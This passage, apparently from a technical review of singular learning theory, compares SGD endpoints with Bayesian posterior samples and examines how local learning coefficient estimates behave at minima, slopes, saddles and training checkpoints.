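A second experiment compared SGD with the posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 500 copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units on 512 points from the two-moons dataset, a standard toy classification problem. Each run lasted 200 epochs, with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01. They discarded runs that had not converged, grouped the rest into clusters, and used SGLD to estimate each cluster's posterior mass. One cluster had a larger share of the SGD solutions than of the posterior mass. After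 they corrected for the temperature with $\xi = 0.5$, the two distributions over clusters nearly agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the small divergence suggests. They chose $\xi$ by checking which values made the theoretical distribution match the observed one. They also started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest LLC, and drew 1,000 samples per run at a learning rate of 0.00001. Such short runs could easily miss posterior mass in regions that SGD never visits. A later section covers larger comparisons of trained networks with posterior samples, which use other methods.

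The paper's claim is more limited than its title. It applies to plain SGD with reasonable hyperparameters, and to a local stationary distribution "if it exists".

### Decaying learning rates, momentum and Adam

All these stationary distributions assume a fixed learning rate, but practitioners usually lower it toward zero during training. This also lowers the temperature, and the weights settle near the bottom of their current basin. The distribution follows the changing temperature more closely when more training time remains, measured as the sum of the remaining learning rates. A direction with curvature $h$ needs a time of about $1/h$ to adjust. If the learning rate falls linearly from 0.1 to zero over 100,000 steps, the total time is 5,000, so directions with curvature below about 0.0002 never reach equilibrium.

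Parameters adjust most slowly along degenerate directions. For $L = w^2/2$, gradient flow from $w = 1$ takes time $\frac{1}{2}\log n$ to reach the posterior's width of $n^{-1/2}$, which is about 7 for a million examples. For $L = w^4/4$, the posterior's width is about $n^{-1/4}$, and reaching it takes time of about $\sqrt{n}/2$, or 500 for a million examples. Singular learning theory is mainly about degenerate directions, where a stationary distribution is least likely to describe a finished run.

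Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, is a milder complication. Mandt and colleagues show that, under their quadratic assumptions, it changes the scale of the stationary covariance but not its shape. With the common momentum setting of 0.9, the covariance is ten times larger than without momentum at the same learning rate. This result may not hold beyond the quadratic case.

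Adam also changes the shape of the distribution, because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradient. Suppose $C$ and $H$ are equal and diagonal, and noise dominates the gradients. Ignoring momentum, a weight with curvature $h$ then has the following variance.

| Method | Variance | Ratio of widths for curvatures 1 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior at $\beta = 1$ | $1/(nh)$ | 10 |
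| Adam | $\eta/(2\sqrt{Bh})$ | 3.2 |
| SGD | $\eta/(2B)$ | 1 |

In this simple case, Adam's distribution is closer in shape to the posterior than SGD's, but no learning rate makes it match exactly, because Adam divides the gradient by the square root of its variance, while the matrix that Mandt and colleagues derived divides it by the variance itself.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker also repeated some experiments with Adam and found that their theory fits less consistently. For TinyStories-1M, $d_s$ was 36.6 and the LLC estimate was 32.05, which violates the predicted bound. In their MNIST runs, the LLC correlated strongly with how far the weights had moved under SGD but not under Adam. They suggest that Adam in effect changes how distance is measured in weight space, so the geometry behind the LLC may not govern how Adam moves the weights.

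## How closely do trained networks match Bayesian samples in experiments?

Researchers can compare training with Bayesian inference without knowing the stationary distribution of SGD. They train many networks, draw samples from a posterior, and check whether the two collections agree. Most experiments have compared functions or predictions, which can agree even when the weights are distributed differently, because many settings of the weights give the same function.

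### How often training finds the same function

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) defines a function by the labels that a network gives to a small test set. The test set is typically 100 images with two possible labels, which allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, functions. The paper's ideal Bayesian learner draws weights at random, as if initializing a network, and keeps only the draws that classify every training example correctly. A function's posterior probability is the share of the kept draws that compute it.

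For SGD, they trained the same architecture between 10,000 and a million times from different random starting weights. They stopped each run after the first epoch with no training errors and counted how often each function appeared.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues compared a million SGD runs with a million approximate Bayesian samples. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and learned to separate odd from even digits on 10,000 MNIST images, with squared error as the loss. A few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability under both methods, and the probabilities the two methods gave a function were typically within a factor of ten of each other.

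A factor of ten in probability is a difference of 2.3 in free energy. With 10,000 examples, that is equivalent to a difference of 0.25 in $\lambda$. This is small compared with the LLC estimates of real networks, which are often in the tens or hundreds, but as large as many of the differences in toy models.

The match was much weaker after they randomized 20 percent of the training labels.

| Quantity | True labels, 100 test images | 20 percent random labels, 50 test images |
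|---|---|---|
| Mean test error, SGD | 1.88% | 13.4% |
| Mean test error, Bayesian samples | 1.61% | 5.80% |
| Share of SGD runs with a function that both methods found | 97.70% | 24.3% |
| Share of Bayesian samples with such a function | 99.96% | 99.3% |

Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD matches the posterior only when the posterior favors some functions very strongly. On clean data, the probabilities of different functions vary by many orders of magnitude, which can outweigh the effects of the optimizer's details. Random labels reduce this variation. Part of the gap between SGD and the posterior may also come from the Bayesian calculation, which allows for Gaussian noise in the labels, while every SGD run had to fit all the labels, including the wrong ones.

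The agreement on clean data is also less detailed than it appears from the number of functions. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly a product of one factor per image. Two methods with similar error rates on each of the 100 images will therefore roughly agree on the probabilities of hundreds of functions.

Convolutional networks on clothing images and a recurrent network on film reviews gave similar correlations, as did optimizers such as Adam. But the optimizer's settings affected the results. With Adam and cross-entropy loss, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the mean test error on MNIST from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. Quadrupling the learning rate then lowered it to 2.14 percent. The posterior does not depend on either setting, so it cannot explain these differences.

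### What the Gaussian process approximation leaves open

Random draws of the weights would almost never fit 10,000 labels, so Mingard and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process. A network's output is a sum of contributions from its last hidden units, so if the weights are independent random draws and the layers are very wide, the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian by a central limit theorem. Their covariance $k(x, x')$ depends only on the architecture and the variances of the random weights.

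Let $K$ be the matrix of these covariances for the training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of covariances between the training inputs and a test input $x$, $y$ the vector of training labels coded as −1 or 1, and $s^2$ the noise variance. The posterior for the output at $x$ is then Gaussian with

$$\text{mean } k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance } k(x, x) - k_*^\top (K + s^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

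The same formulas in matrix form give the joint distribution of the outputs on all the test inputs. The signs of the outputs in one sample from it give a function. This works for squared error. For cross-entropy, Mingard and colleagues needed a further approximation, and the probabilities matched less closely.

The calculation averages over all the weights of an infinitely wide network, so it produces no weight samples and no value of $\lambda$. It also fixes the covariance $k$ before using any data, so the hidden layers do not learn features. Earlier work had found that Gaussian processes approximate the functions of untrained, finite networks well. But the approximation may not stay accurate after conditioning on 10,000 labels, because an untrained network is extremely unlikely to produce those labels.

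They also tried the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. The functions it produced covered only 65.8 percent of the SGD runs. On this measure, the Bayesian approximation was closer to SGD than the neural tangent kernel was.

### Sampling the posterior of a finite network

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) samples the weights of finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that keeps the posterior stationary. The paper computes every gradient on the full dataset, which removes minibatch noise.

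They applied HMC to a 20-layer residual network on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 gradient steps. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240. The computation was equivalent to more than 60 million epochs of SGD. They also sampled a network that classifies film reviews from the IMDB dataset.

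The ratio of the variance of the pooled chains to the average variance within a chain is a check on convergence. A ratio near 1 means a single chain covers about the same range as all of them together. The ratio was below 1.1 for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on IMDB. Most individual weights also had ratios near 1, but some had very large ones, so the chains had not converged to the same distribution over weights.

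These ratios can be large even when the chains explore regions with the same shape and the same LLC. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so every solution has many copies in weight space. Chains that stay near different copies can have different values for individual weights.

On ordinary test data, the averaged HMC predictions had higher accuracy and likelihood than a single SGD network or an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks. The predictive distributions of the ensemble and of SGLD, the sampler most often used to estimate LLCs, were about equally close to HMC's, but neither matched it. The methods differed more on corrupted images, where HMC did worst. At high levels of corruption, even a single SGD network did better.

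### Cold posteriors

A year earlier, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had found that sharpened posteriors predicted better than the exact posterior. They sampled from

$$p_T(w) \propto \exp(-U(w)/T), \qquad U(w) = nL_n(w) - \log\varphi(w).$$

At $T = 1$ this is the Bayesian posterior. A cold posterior has $T < 1$, which is equivalent to counting each example $1/T$ times and raising the prior to the power $1/T$.

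For a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy and cross-entropy improved markedly at temperatures below $T = 1/10$. Even at $T = 0.0001$, the averaged predictions were better than those at $T = 1$ and those of a single SGD network. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. On synthetic data drawn from the model's own prior, $T = 1$ was best, as Bayesian theory predicts for a correct model.

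Watanabe's formula for other temperatures shows one way cooling can help. Lowering the temperature $T = 1/\beta$ reduces the excess loss of the averaged prediction if the singular fluctuation $\nu$ is smaller than $\lambda$. This happens when the model $N(\mu, 1)$ is fitted to data with variance 1/4, where $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\nu = 1/8$. Cooling from $T = 1$ toward zero reduces the excess from $0.5/n$ to $0.125/n$, because the data are less noisy than the model assumes. The formula is for a fixed model and large $n$, so it may not predict the size of the effect in networks with more weights than examples.

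Aitchison's explanation of the cold posterior effect relies on a similar mismatch. People who build image datasets often discard examples that annotators disagree on, so the remaining labels are unusually reliable. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), this curation explains only part of the effect.

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect largely to data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images. The usual likelihood does not correctly count the extra evidence from these copies. When Izmailov's group reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, the effect disappeared. With HMC on IMDB, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and likelihood of all the temperatures they tried. The two groups disagreed about the best temperature on IMDB despite using the same architecture. Image augmentation cannot explain this, so differences in the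 samplers or priors may be responsible.

*Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reports that each of the three factors in its title can produce the cold posterior effect alone. Zhang, Wu and colleagues later proved that the effect occurs only if the Bayesian posterior underfits, a result included in the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024). Misspecification can cause such underfitting but doesn't always.

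These results mean that any claim that SGD matches "the posterior" must specify the temperature. The usual LLC estimator samples at $\beta = 1/\log n$. For 50,000 examples this is $T \approx 11$, more than 100 times the temperatures at which Wenzel and colleagues found the best predictions on CIFAR-10. Good predictions from a cold posterior are therefore little evidence about the region that the LLC estimator samples.

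### SGD endpoints on degenerate landscapes

In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer (2024) asked whether SGD endpoints are distributed like a posterior at low temperature, and compared weights directly in models with one or two parameters. The models output $Q(w)x$, where $Q$ is a polynomial. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the targets are pure noise of variance one, so the excess loss is proportional to $Q(w)^2$. The learning coefficients in the table follow from the volume law.

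| Loss, up to a constant | Learning coefficients | Where SGD ended |
|---|---|---|
| $(w + w_0)^2(w - w_0)^4$ | 1/2 at $-w_0$, 1/4 at $w_0$ | Almost always near $w_0$ |
| $(w + w_0)^4(w - w_0)^6$ | 1/4 at $-w_0$, 1/6 at $w_0$ | In the basin where it started |
| $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)^2 w_1^2$ | 1/2 on the line $w_1 = 0$, 1/3 at the origin | Moving slowly along the line toward the origin |
| $(w_1^2 + w_2^2)^2 w_1^4$ | 1/4 on the line and at the origin | Spread along the line |

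In the first row, SGD and the posterior favor the same minimum, but probably for different reasons. Corlouer ran 10,000 trajectories of 500 steps with $w_0 = 1.8$, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01. The second derivative of the tabulated loss at $-w_0$ is $32w_0^4$, or about 336. Gradient descent cannot settle at a quadratic minimum with curvature above $2/\eta$, which is 200 here. The post writes the batch loss with a factor of 1/2, which would lower the curvature to 168, below the limit but close to it. Corlouer found that escape from a minimum depended mainly on the learning rate and the sharpness of the minimum, and much less on the batch size $B$. If SGD behaved like a Gibbs sampler with a temperature proportional to $\eta/B$, the batch size would matter as much as the learning rate.

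In the second row, no trajectory left the less degenerate basin, even though the posterior eventually concentrates in the more degenerate one. But it does so extremely slowly. Ignoring sampling noise, with a flat prior and $w_0 = 1$, the more degenerate basin has about $1.7\,n^{1/12}$ times the posterior mass of the other. It has 84 percent of the mass at a million examples, and reaching 99 percent would take about $10^{21}$ examples.

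In the two-dimensional cases, the path of SGD depends on its noise, whose covariance is proportional to $\nabla Q\,\nabla Q^\top$. In the third row, $\nabla Q$ is nonzero on the line away from the origin, so minibatch noise pushes the weights off the line, and the loss gradient then moves them toward the origin. In the fourth row, $\nabla Q$ is zero everywhere on the line, so there is no noise there and the weights get stuck. Corlouer ran 1,000 trajectories of 5,000 steps in each case.

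In the fourth row, the learning coefficients are equal and only the multiplicity is higher at the origin, although the post describes the origin as more degenerate by the learning coefficient. The posterior therefore favors the origin by a factor that grows only like $\log n$, so the second row is a clearer example of SGD failing to follow $\lambda$. Corlouer acknowledges that these models are very far from real networks, which have many more dimensions and are often nonlinear in their inputs.

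### Why agreement in functions is not enough

Learners with the same distribution over weights have the same distribution over functions, but the converse is false. In the third landscape, every point on the line $w_1 = 0$ computes the zero function. Two learners would therefore make the same predictions on every input even if one always ended at the origin, where the LLC is 1/3, and the other spread along the rest of the line, where the LLC is 1/2.

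Counting functions also does not measure how fast volumes shrink as the loss tolerance decreases, which is what $\lambda$ describes. Suppose one region has excess loss $0.01w^2$ and another has $w^4$. At a tolerance of 0.0001, both near-optimal sets are intervals of length 0.2, although $\lambda$ is 1/2 in the first region and 1/4 in the second. At a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, the lengths are 0.002 and 0.02. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues support the idea that SGD favors functions with a large volume of weights, but they do not measure $\lambda$.

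Different claims about $\lambda$ therefore need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| SGD favors functions that occupy a large volume | Agreement in how often each function appears |
| The averaged prediction of many trained networks has excess loss $\lambda/n$ | Agreement in averaged predictions, accurate to much less than $\lambda/n$ |
| Training favors regions with a low learning coefficient | Agreement in the probabilities of regions of weight space |
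| The weights found by one training run have a particular LLC | An accurate sampler near those weights, but no agreement between SGD and the posterior |

The second claim requires high accuracy, because $\lambda/n$ is only 0.002 when $\lambda = 100$ and $n = 50{,}000$ examples. The formula still does not apply to an individual trained network.

More recent work on larger networks mainly helps with the last claim. *From Global to Local* tests samplers on models with up to about 100 million parameters and finds that SGLD works best when it rescales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. The benchmark does not guarantee that a sampler covers the global posterior, or test whether SGD reaches regions in proportion to their posterior mass. The tempered posterior that Hennick and De Baerdemacker derive for SGD is also a local result, so it does not establish that training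 favors regions with a low learning coefficient.

### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would compare the probabilities of regions in weight space as the dataset grows. It could use a small network with two regions, $A$ and $B$, that contain the same best function but have different, exactly known learning coefficients. The two regions then have the same minimum loss on every dataset, so misfit cannot favor either one. If their multiplicities are equal, the free energy formula gives

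$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n + \text{a bounded term}.$$

Experimenters would train many networks at several values of $n$ and count how many end in each region. They would estimate the posterior masses separately, with samplers that do not start from SGD solutions, and would treat permuted copies of a network as the same solution. For both the trained networks and the posterior, they could plot the log odds of region A over region B against $\log n$. If training follows the learning coefficient as the posterior does, both plots should have slope $\lambda_B - \lambda_A$ for large $n$.

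A thousand runs at each dataset size would be enough. If $\lambda$ differs by 1/2, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples should change the log odds by 2.3. The standard error of that change is about 0.09 if the runs split roughly equally. Even a difference of 1/12 in $\lambda$ would change the log odds by 0.38, about four standard errors. The runs should use many independently drawn datasets, because the bounded term varies from one dataset to the next.

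Corlouer's second landscape is a one-dimensional version of this test. No run crossed the barrier, so the starting points determined the share of runs in each basin. If that remains true as $n$ grows, the slope for SGD is zero, compared with 1/12 for the posterior.

The test should also vary the learning rate, batch size and length of training. With a fixed learning rate and batch size, the effective temperature of SGD does not fall as $n$ grows, so its odds might not change even if it reached a stationary distribution. Repeating the runs with a learning rate proportional to $1/n$, and enough steps to compensate, would help separate this effect from a failure to cross barriers. The test should also include pairs of regions where fewer starting points lead to the one with the lower $\lambda$. Otherwise, a broad basin could collect more runs just because more of them begin there.

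## What does a learning coefficient mean away from a minimum?

Estimating the LLC of a trained network requires a local minimum of the population loss to measure around, though it does not require SGD to sample from the posterior. Researchers often estimate LLCs at checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, but most checkpoints are not minima of any loss. The estimator still returns a number at these checkpoints, even though the LLC is not defined there.

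### Four kinds of point

| Where researchers evaluate $\lambda$ | Does $\lambda$ have a definition there? | What the theorems provide |
|---|---|---|
| Global minimum of $L$ | Yes | Free energy and prediction formulas for the whole model |
| Local minimum of $L$ | Yes, inside a small ball | Free energy of the ball, under extra conditions |
| Minimum of $L_n$ | Only through a nearby minimum of $L$ | Convergence of the estimate to the nearby minimum's coefficient, if the fitted weights approach it |
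| Any other checkpoint | No | Nothing |

For the free energy formula at a local minimum $w^*$, Lau and colleagues require relatively finite variance, a prior that is positive at $w^*$, and a ball around $w^*$ that contains no equally good but more degenerate point. The loss $w_1^2w_2^4$ shows why the last condition matters. The LLC is 1/2 at the point $(0, 0.5)$, but a ball of radius 0.6 around this point also contains part of the line $w_2 = 0$, where the LLC is 1/4, so the free energy of the ball grows like $\frac14 \log n$.

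At a minimum of the training loss, the learning coefficient could refer to the exponent of the population loss or that of the training loss itself. In the earlier network with output $w^2x$ and a true slope of zero, $K = w^4/2$ and $\lambda = 1/4$ at $w = 0$. On a finite dataset the best-fitting slope is some small number $s$, and the training loss is $(w^2 - s)^2/2$ plus a constant. This loss is quadratic at its minima whether $s$ is positive or negative, so its own volume exponent is 1/2. With a million examples, $|s|$ is typically about 0.001, and the estimator returns about 0.21 if $s$ is positive and 0.31 if it is negative, ignoring the Gaussian localization. Both values are closer to the population coefficient of 1/4 than to 1/2, because at $\beta = 1/\log n$ the samples spread too widely for the small quadratic term to dominate the loss.

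At a checkpoint where the loss has a nonzero gradient, the volume law gives no useful exponent. The set of nearby weights with loss below $L(w^*) + \varepsilon$ includes all those with loss below $L(w^*)$, so its volume tends to a positive constant as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero. This would make the exponent zero regardless of the local geometry.

### Why a Gaussian cannot replace the ball everywhere

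The estimator's Gaussian factor, of strength $\gamma$, makes distant weights less likely, but unlike the ball in the definition it does not exclude them. Suppose that a region at distance $r$ from a local minimum has a loss lower by $\Delta$. It gains $n\beta\Delta$ in the exponent of the sampling density and loses $\gamma r^2/2$. To keep an exact sampler at $w^*$ as $n$ grows, we therefore need

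$$\gamma > \frac{2n\beta\Delta}{r^2}.$$

But a large $\gamma$ distorts the estimate. In a direction where the loss is $hw^2/2$, the estimator returns

$$\frac{n\beta h}{2(n\beta h + \gamma)}$$

instead of 1/2. If $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $n\beta$, this error does not disappear with more data. So at a local minimum with lower loss elsewhere, no choice of $\gamma$ lets an exact sampler recover the LLC in the limit. This limits the conjecture of Lau and colleagues that the Gaussian version has the same coefficient as the ball for suitable $\gamma$.

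For a million examples, $\Delta = 0.01$ and $r = 1$, the inequality requires $\gamma$ above about 1,450. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 when there are problems with the sampling chains. Estimates at such minima rely on the sampler stopping before it reaches the lower region.

Samplers sometimes leave the critical point where they started and move to a region of lower loss. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) estimates local learning coefficients (LLCs) at several critical points of a small network that stores more features than it has hidden dimensions. The estimates were close to the theoretical values at critical points with low loss. At those with higher loss, a poorly chosen step size could make the chain drop into a lower-loss configuration. The paper's procedure discards any chain with more than 5 percent of its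 samples below the starting loss. After tuning, the order of the estimates agreed with theory. Discarding those chains also removes some of the lowest estimates, which biases the average upward.

### The estimator on a slope

Suppose that the loss near a checkpoint at $w^* = 0$ is a straight slope, $L = gw$, and ignore sampling noise. The density $\exp(-n\beta gw - \gamma w^2/2)$ is Gaussian with mean $-n\beta g/\gamma$ and variance $1/\gamma$. The average loss of the samples is therefore below the loss at $w^*$, and

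$$\hat\lambda = -\frac{(n\beta g)^2}{\gamma}.$$

With a million examples and $\beta = 1/\log n$, the factor $n\beta$ is about 72,400. For $g = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 100$, the samples move 0.72 down the slope on average. This changes the loss by −0.00072, and multiplying this change by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of about −52. A true learning coefficient cannot be negative, because the volume of nearly optimal weights cannot increase as the tolerance shrinks.

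Curvature can make the estimate positive again. For $L = gw + hw^2/2$, write $N = n\beta$ and $P = Nh + \gamma$. The samples are Gaussian with mean $-Ng/P$ and variance $1/P$, which gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{Nh}{2P} - \frac{N^2g^2(Nh + 2\gamma)}{2P^2}.$$

The estimate is positive when $h(Nh + \gamma) > Ng^2(Nh + 2\gamma)$. If localization is weak compared with curvature, this simplifies to $h > Ng^2$. In the numerical example, the estimate turns positive at a curvature of about 0.074. At that curvature, the bottom of the basin is only 0.014 from the checkpoint, and the loss there is only 0.000007 lower.

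More generally, if the chain settles in a basin with coefficient $\lambda$ whose floor is $\Delta$ below the checkpoint, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat\lambda \approx \lambda - n\beta\Delta.$$

For $\lambda = 100$ and a million examples, the estimate becomes negative once $\Delta$ exceeds 0.0014. The loss of a partly trained network can usually still fall by much more than that.

An estimate can be positive even when the weights are not at a minimum. If the loss is a sum of terms in separate directions, the terms' contributions to the estimate add up. Two hundred strongly curved directions with no slope together contribute nearly 100. Adding the straight slope above lowers the total to about 48, which still looks plausible for a learning coefficient.

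*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* estimates $\lambda$ from the variance of the sampled losses instead of their mean. Under the gamma distribution from the volume law, the losses have variance $\lambda/(n\beta)^2$, so multiplying by $(n\beta)^2$ gives $\lambda$ without any reference loss. The paper tests the method on the losses $u^2$ and $u^2v^2$ after adding an unknown constant, and along SGD trajectories of deep networks. In a quadratic basin with weak localization, the variance gives the correct 1/2 even if the chain starts partway up the side. On the straight slope, it gives about $+52$. The estimate is guaranteed to be positive, apart from errors in correcting for noise, so its sign can't show that the checkpoint has no LLC.

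### Saddles

At a saddle the gradient is zero, but the loss curves downward in some directions. Suppose that in one direction it is $-kw^2/2$. If $\gamma > n\beta k$, this direction contributes

$$-\frac{n\beta k}{2(\gamma - n\beta k)}$$

to the estimate. For $k = 0.001$ and the settings above, the contribution is −1.3. Three strongly curved upward directions add 1.5, so the estimate for a saddle with all four directions is about 0.19.

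If $\gamma$ is smaller than $n\beta k$, the Gaussian factor is too weak to keep the samples near the saddle, and they spread until other terms in the loss stop them. With $-kw^2/2 + w^4/4$ and $k = 0.1$, they settle near two minima 0.0025 below the saddle, and the estimate is about −180. A small change in downward curvature can therefore change the estimate from slightly low to very negative.

### The calibration on deep linear networks

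The best evidence for the estimator's accuracy comes from deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. Aoyagi derived these networks' exact learning coefficients. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compared these values with estimates for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues then repeated the comparison at minima that SGD found.

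They generated more than 500 networks at random, in six groups by size. Networks in the largest size group had up to 40 hidden layers, with widths between 500 and 3,000. On average, they reduced the rank of half the weight matrices at random to make the true network more degenerate. Each dataset contained 100,000 or a million inputs, and the true network produced the outputs. They set $\gamma = 1$, ran SGLD for 10,000 to 50,000 steps, and used only the last tenth of each chain. Some runs failed because the chains became unstable.

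The estimates closely matched the exact values at every size. They remained accurate when started from weights found by 50,000 steps of SGD instead of the true weights. This is strong evidence that SGLD can measure degeneracy in very high dimensions, where the coefficient may be far below half the parameter count.

But the setting is favorable in several ways. The true network belongs to the model, so misfit is zero and relatively finite variance holds automatically. The outputs contain no noise, so the squared error at the true weights is zero, its lowest possible value, which rules out negative estimates there. The inputs far outnumber the input dimensions, so they determine the linear map uniquely. The training loss $L_n$ and the population loss $L$ therefore have the same global minimizers. If SGD finds a global minimum of $L_n$, it is also a minimum of $L$, whereas the minima of the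 two losses generally differ when the training data are noisy.

The comparison is also inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among all global minima, while the experiments estimated the LLC at one randomly chosen minimum. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* says the two should be close but that this is uncertain.

In a separate test on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, SGLD's estimates agreed with those from a slower sampler that computes gradients on the full dataset and rejects inaccurate steps. The network's exact coefficient is unknown, so this agreement supports using small batches but doesn't show that the estimates are accurate. These tests also used noise-free data from a known network, and none measured the estimates' accuracy at a checkpoint from before training finished.

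### Defenses of estimates at checkpoints

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimates LLCs throughout training, while acknowledging that typical checkpoints are not at a minimum, as the definition requires. It reports that the estimates are stable when localization is strong enough. It suggests that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current weights, but leaves the explanation open.

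The sampling settings explain part of this stability. For a two-layer language model, the paper uses $n\beta = 100/\log 100 \approx 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$. With these settings, a slope of 0.001 contributes about −0.000005 to the estimate instead of −52. If the nearby basin has a coefficient of 100, its lowest loss would have to be more than 4.6 below the checkpoint's loss for the estimate to be negative. The paper uses a higher temperature because a large $n\beta$ requires smaller sampling steps and longer chains, but the higher temperature also makes the estimate much less sensitive to slopes.

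Strong localization has a cost. When $\gamma$ is much larger than $n\beta$ times the curvature in every direction, the general formula becomes

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{n\beta}{2\gamma}\,\mathrm{tr}(H) - \frac{(n\beta)^2}{\gamma}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. This measures average curvature and slope instead of a volume exponent. With the language model's settings, a direction needs curvature well above 4.6 to contribute close to 1/2. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* does provide some evidence that its estimates are not merely rescaled curvature. In a transformer trained on linear regression problems, the LLC estimate continued to rise after about 20,000 steps, while the trace and largest eigenvalue of $H$ began to fall.

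The localized average is well defined at any checkpoint, provided that its density has a finite integral. We can treat it as a measurement that depends on $w^*$, $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, without calling it a learning coefficient. In practice, the estimate also depends on the length of the chain. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and a step size of 0.00005, and keeps the last 1,500 of 4,000 steps. With the usual SGLD update, the Gaussian factor would need about four million steps to take effect. On a slope $g$, the exact average would give $-90{,}000g^2$, but a chain of this length gives about $-73g^2$. The samples stay local here because of the chain's starting point and short length, not because of the Gaussian factor.

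Comparisons between checkpoints can still be informative if every setting stays the same. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* also reuses the same random noise and batches at each checkpoint, which smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. Lau and colleagues keep the SGLD settings fixed within each set of ResNet experiments so that the estimates can be compared. They removed by hand the rare runs with negative estimates or unstable chains, and report that this only widened the error bars.

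Even with fixed settings, the estimate depends on the gradient, which changes during training. In the example with 200 curved directions and one slope, halving the slope raises the estimate from 48 to 87, although the curvature is the same. A rise in the estimate during training could therefore reflect a shrinking gradient instead of a loss of degeneracy. Repeating the estimate with different values of $\gamma$ would help detect this, because doubling $\gamma$ halves the contribution of a straight slope but barely changes that of a strongly curved direction. The chains must be long enough for $\gamma$ to have an effect.

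Chen and Murfet defend these estimates on more theoretical grounds. They argue that weights can give reliable estimates without being a strict minimum of the population loss, because the estimates ignore weak patterns in the data. The checkpoint may be close to a minimum for a simplified data distribution that leaves out the patterns the network has not yet learned. They describe the inverse temperature as a resolution dial, since lowering it hides smaller features of the loss. This argument is plausible on a plateau, where the remaining gradient comes from rare or weak patterns. It is weaker when the loss is falling quickly because the network is learning a common pattern.

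### Using the network's own outputs as the reference

We can avoid the problem by measuring how much the network's behavior changes instead of how much its loss rises. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) defines the behavioral loss as the average squared difference between the network's outputs at $w$ and at the checkpoint $w^*$. This loss is never negative and is zero at $w^*$, so every checkpoint is a global minimum of its own behavioral loss. It also distinguishes functions that have the same average loss, such as the tied Gaussians with means on a circle.

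Bushnaq and colleagues state that the behavioral LLC is at least as large as the LLC of the training loss, because matching every output is stricter than matching the average loss. Parameters that match every output exactly do also match the loss exactly, but the inequality between the two LLCs can still fail. Suppose the network $w^2x$ is trained to fit a true slope of −1, which it cannot reach. The excess loss around its best setting, $w = 0$, is $w^2 + w^4/2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. The behavioral loss is $w^4$, so the behavioral LLC is only 1/4.

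For a model that outputs probabilities, the natural version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the checkpoint's predictions to those at $w$. This amounts to replacing the real labels with labels drawn from the checkpoint. The new problem is realizable, so relatively finite variance holds, and Watanabe's theorems apply if the remaining conditions hold. But they then describe a Bayesian learner that learns from the checkpoint's labels instead of the real ones.

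Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use this divergence to estimate a volume instead of an exponent. Their region contains every point that can be reached in a straight line from the trained weights while the average divergence stays below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. They choose random directions and use binary search to find the distance $r$ to the cutoff in each one. For a network with $d$ parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^d$ over directions. This volume can be infinite when some weights have no effect, so they measure it with the Gaussian distribution that initializes the network.

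A few directions with unusually large $r$ dominate the average of $r^d$, and a random sample almost always misses them. The basic method therefore underestimates the volume, typically by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using the gradient statistics that Adam stores during training.

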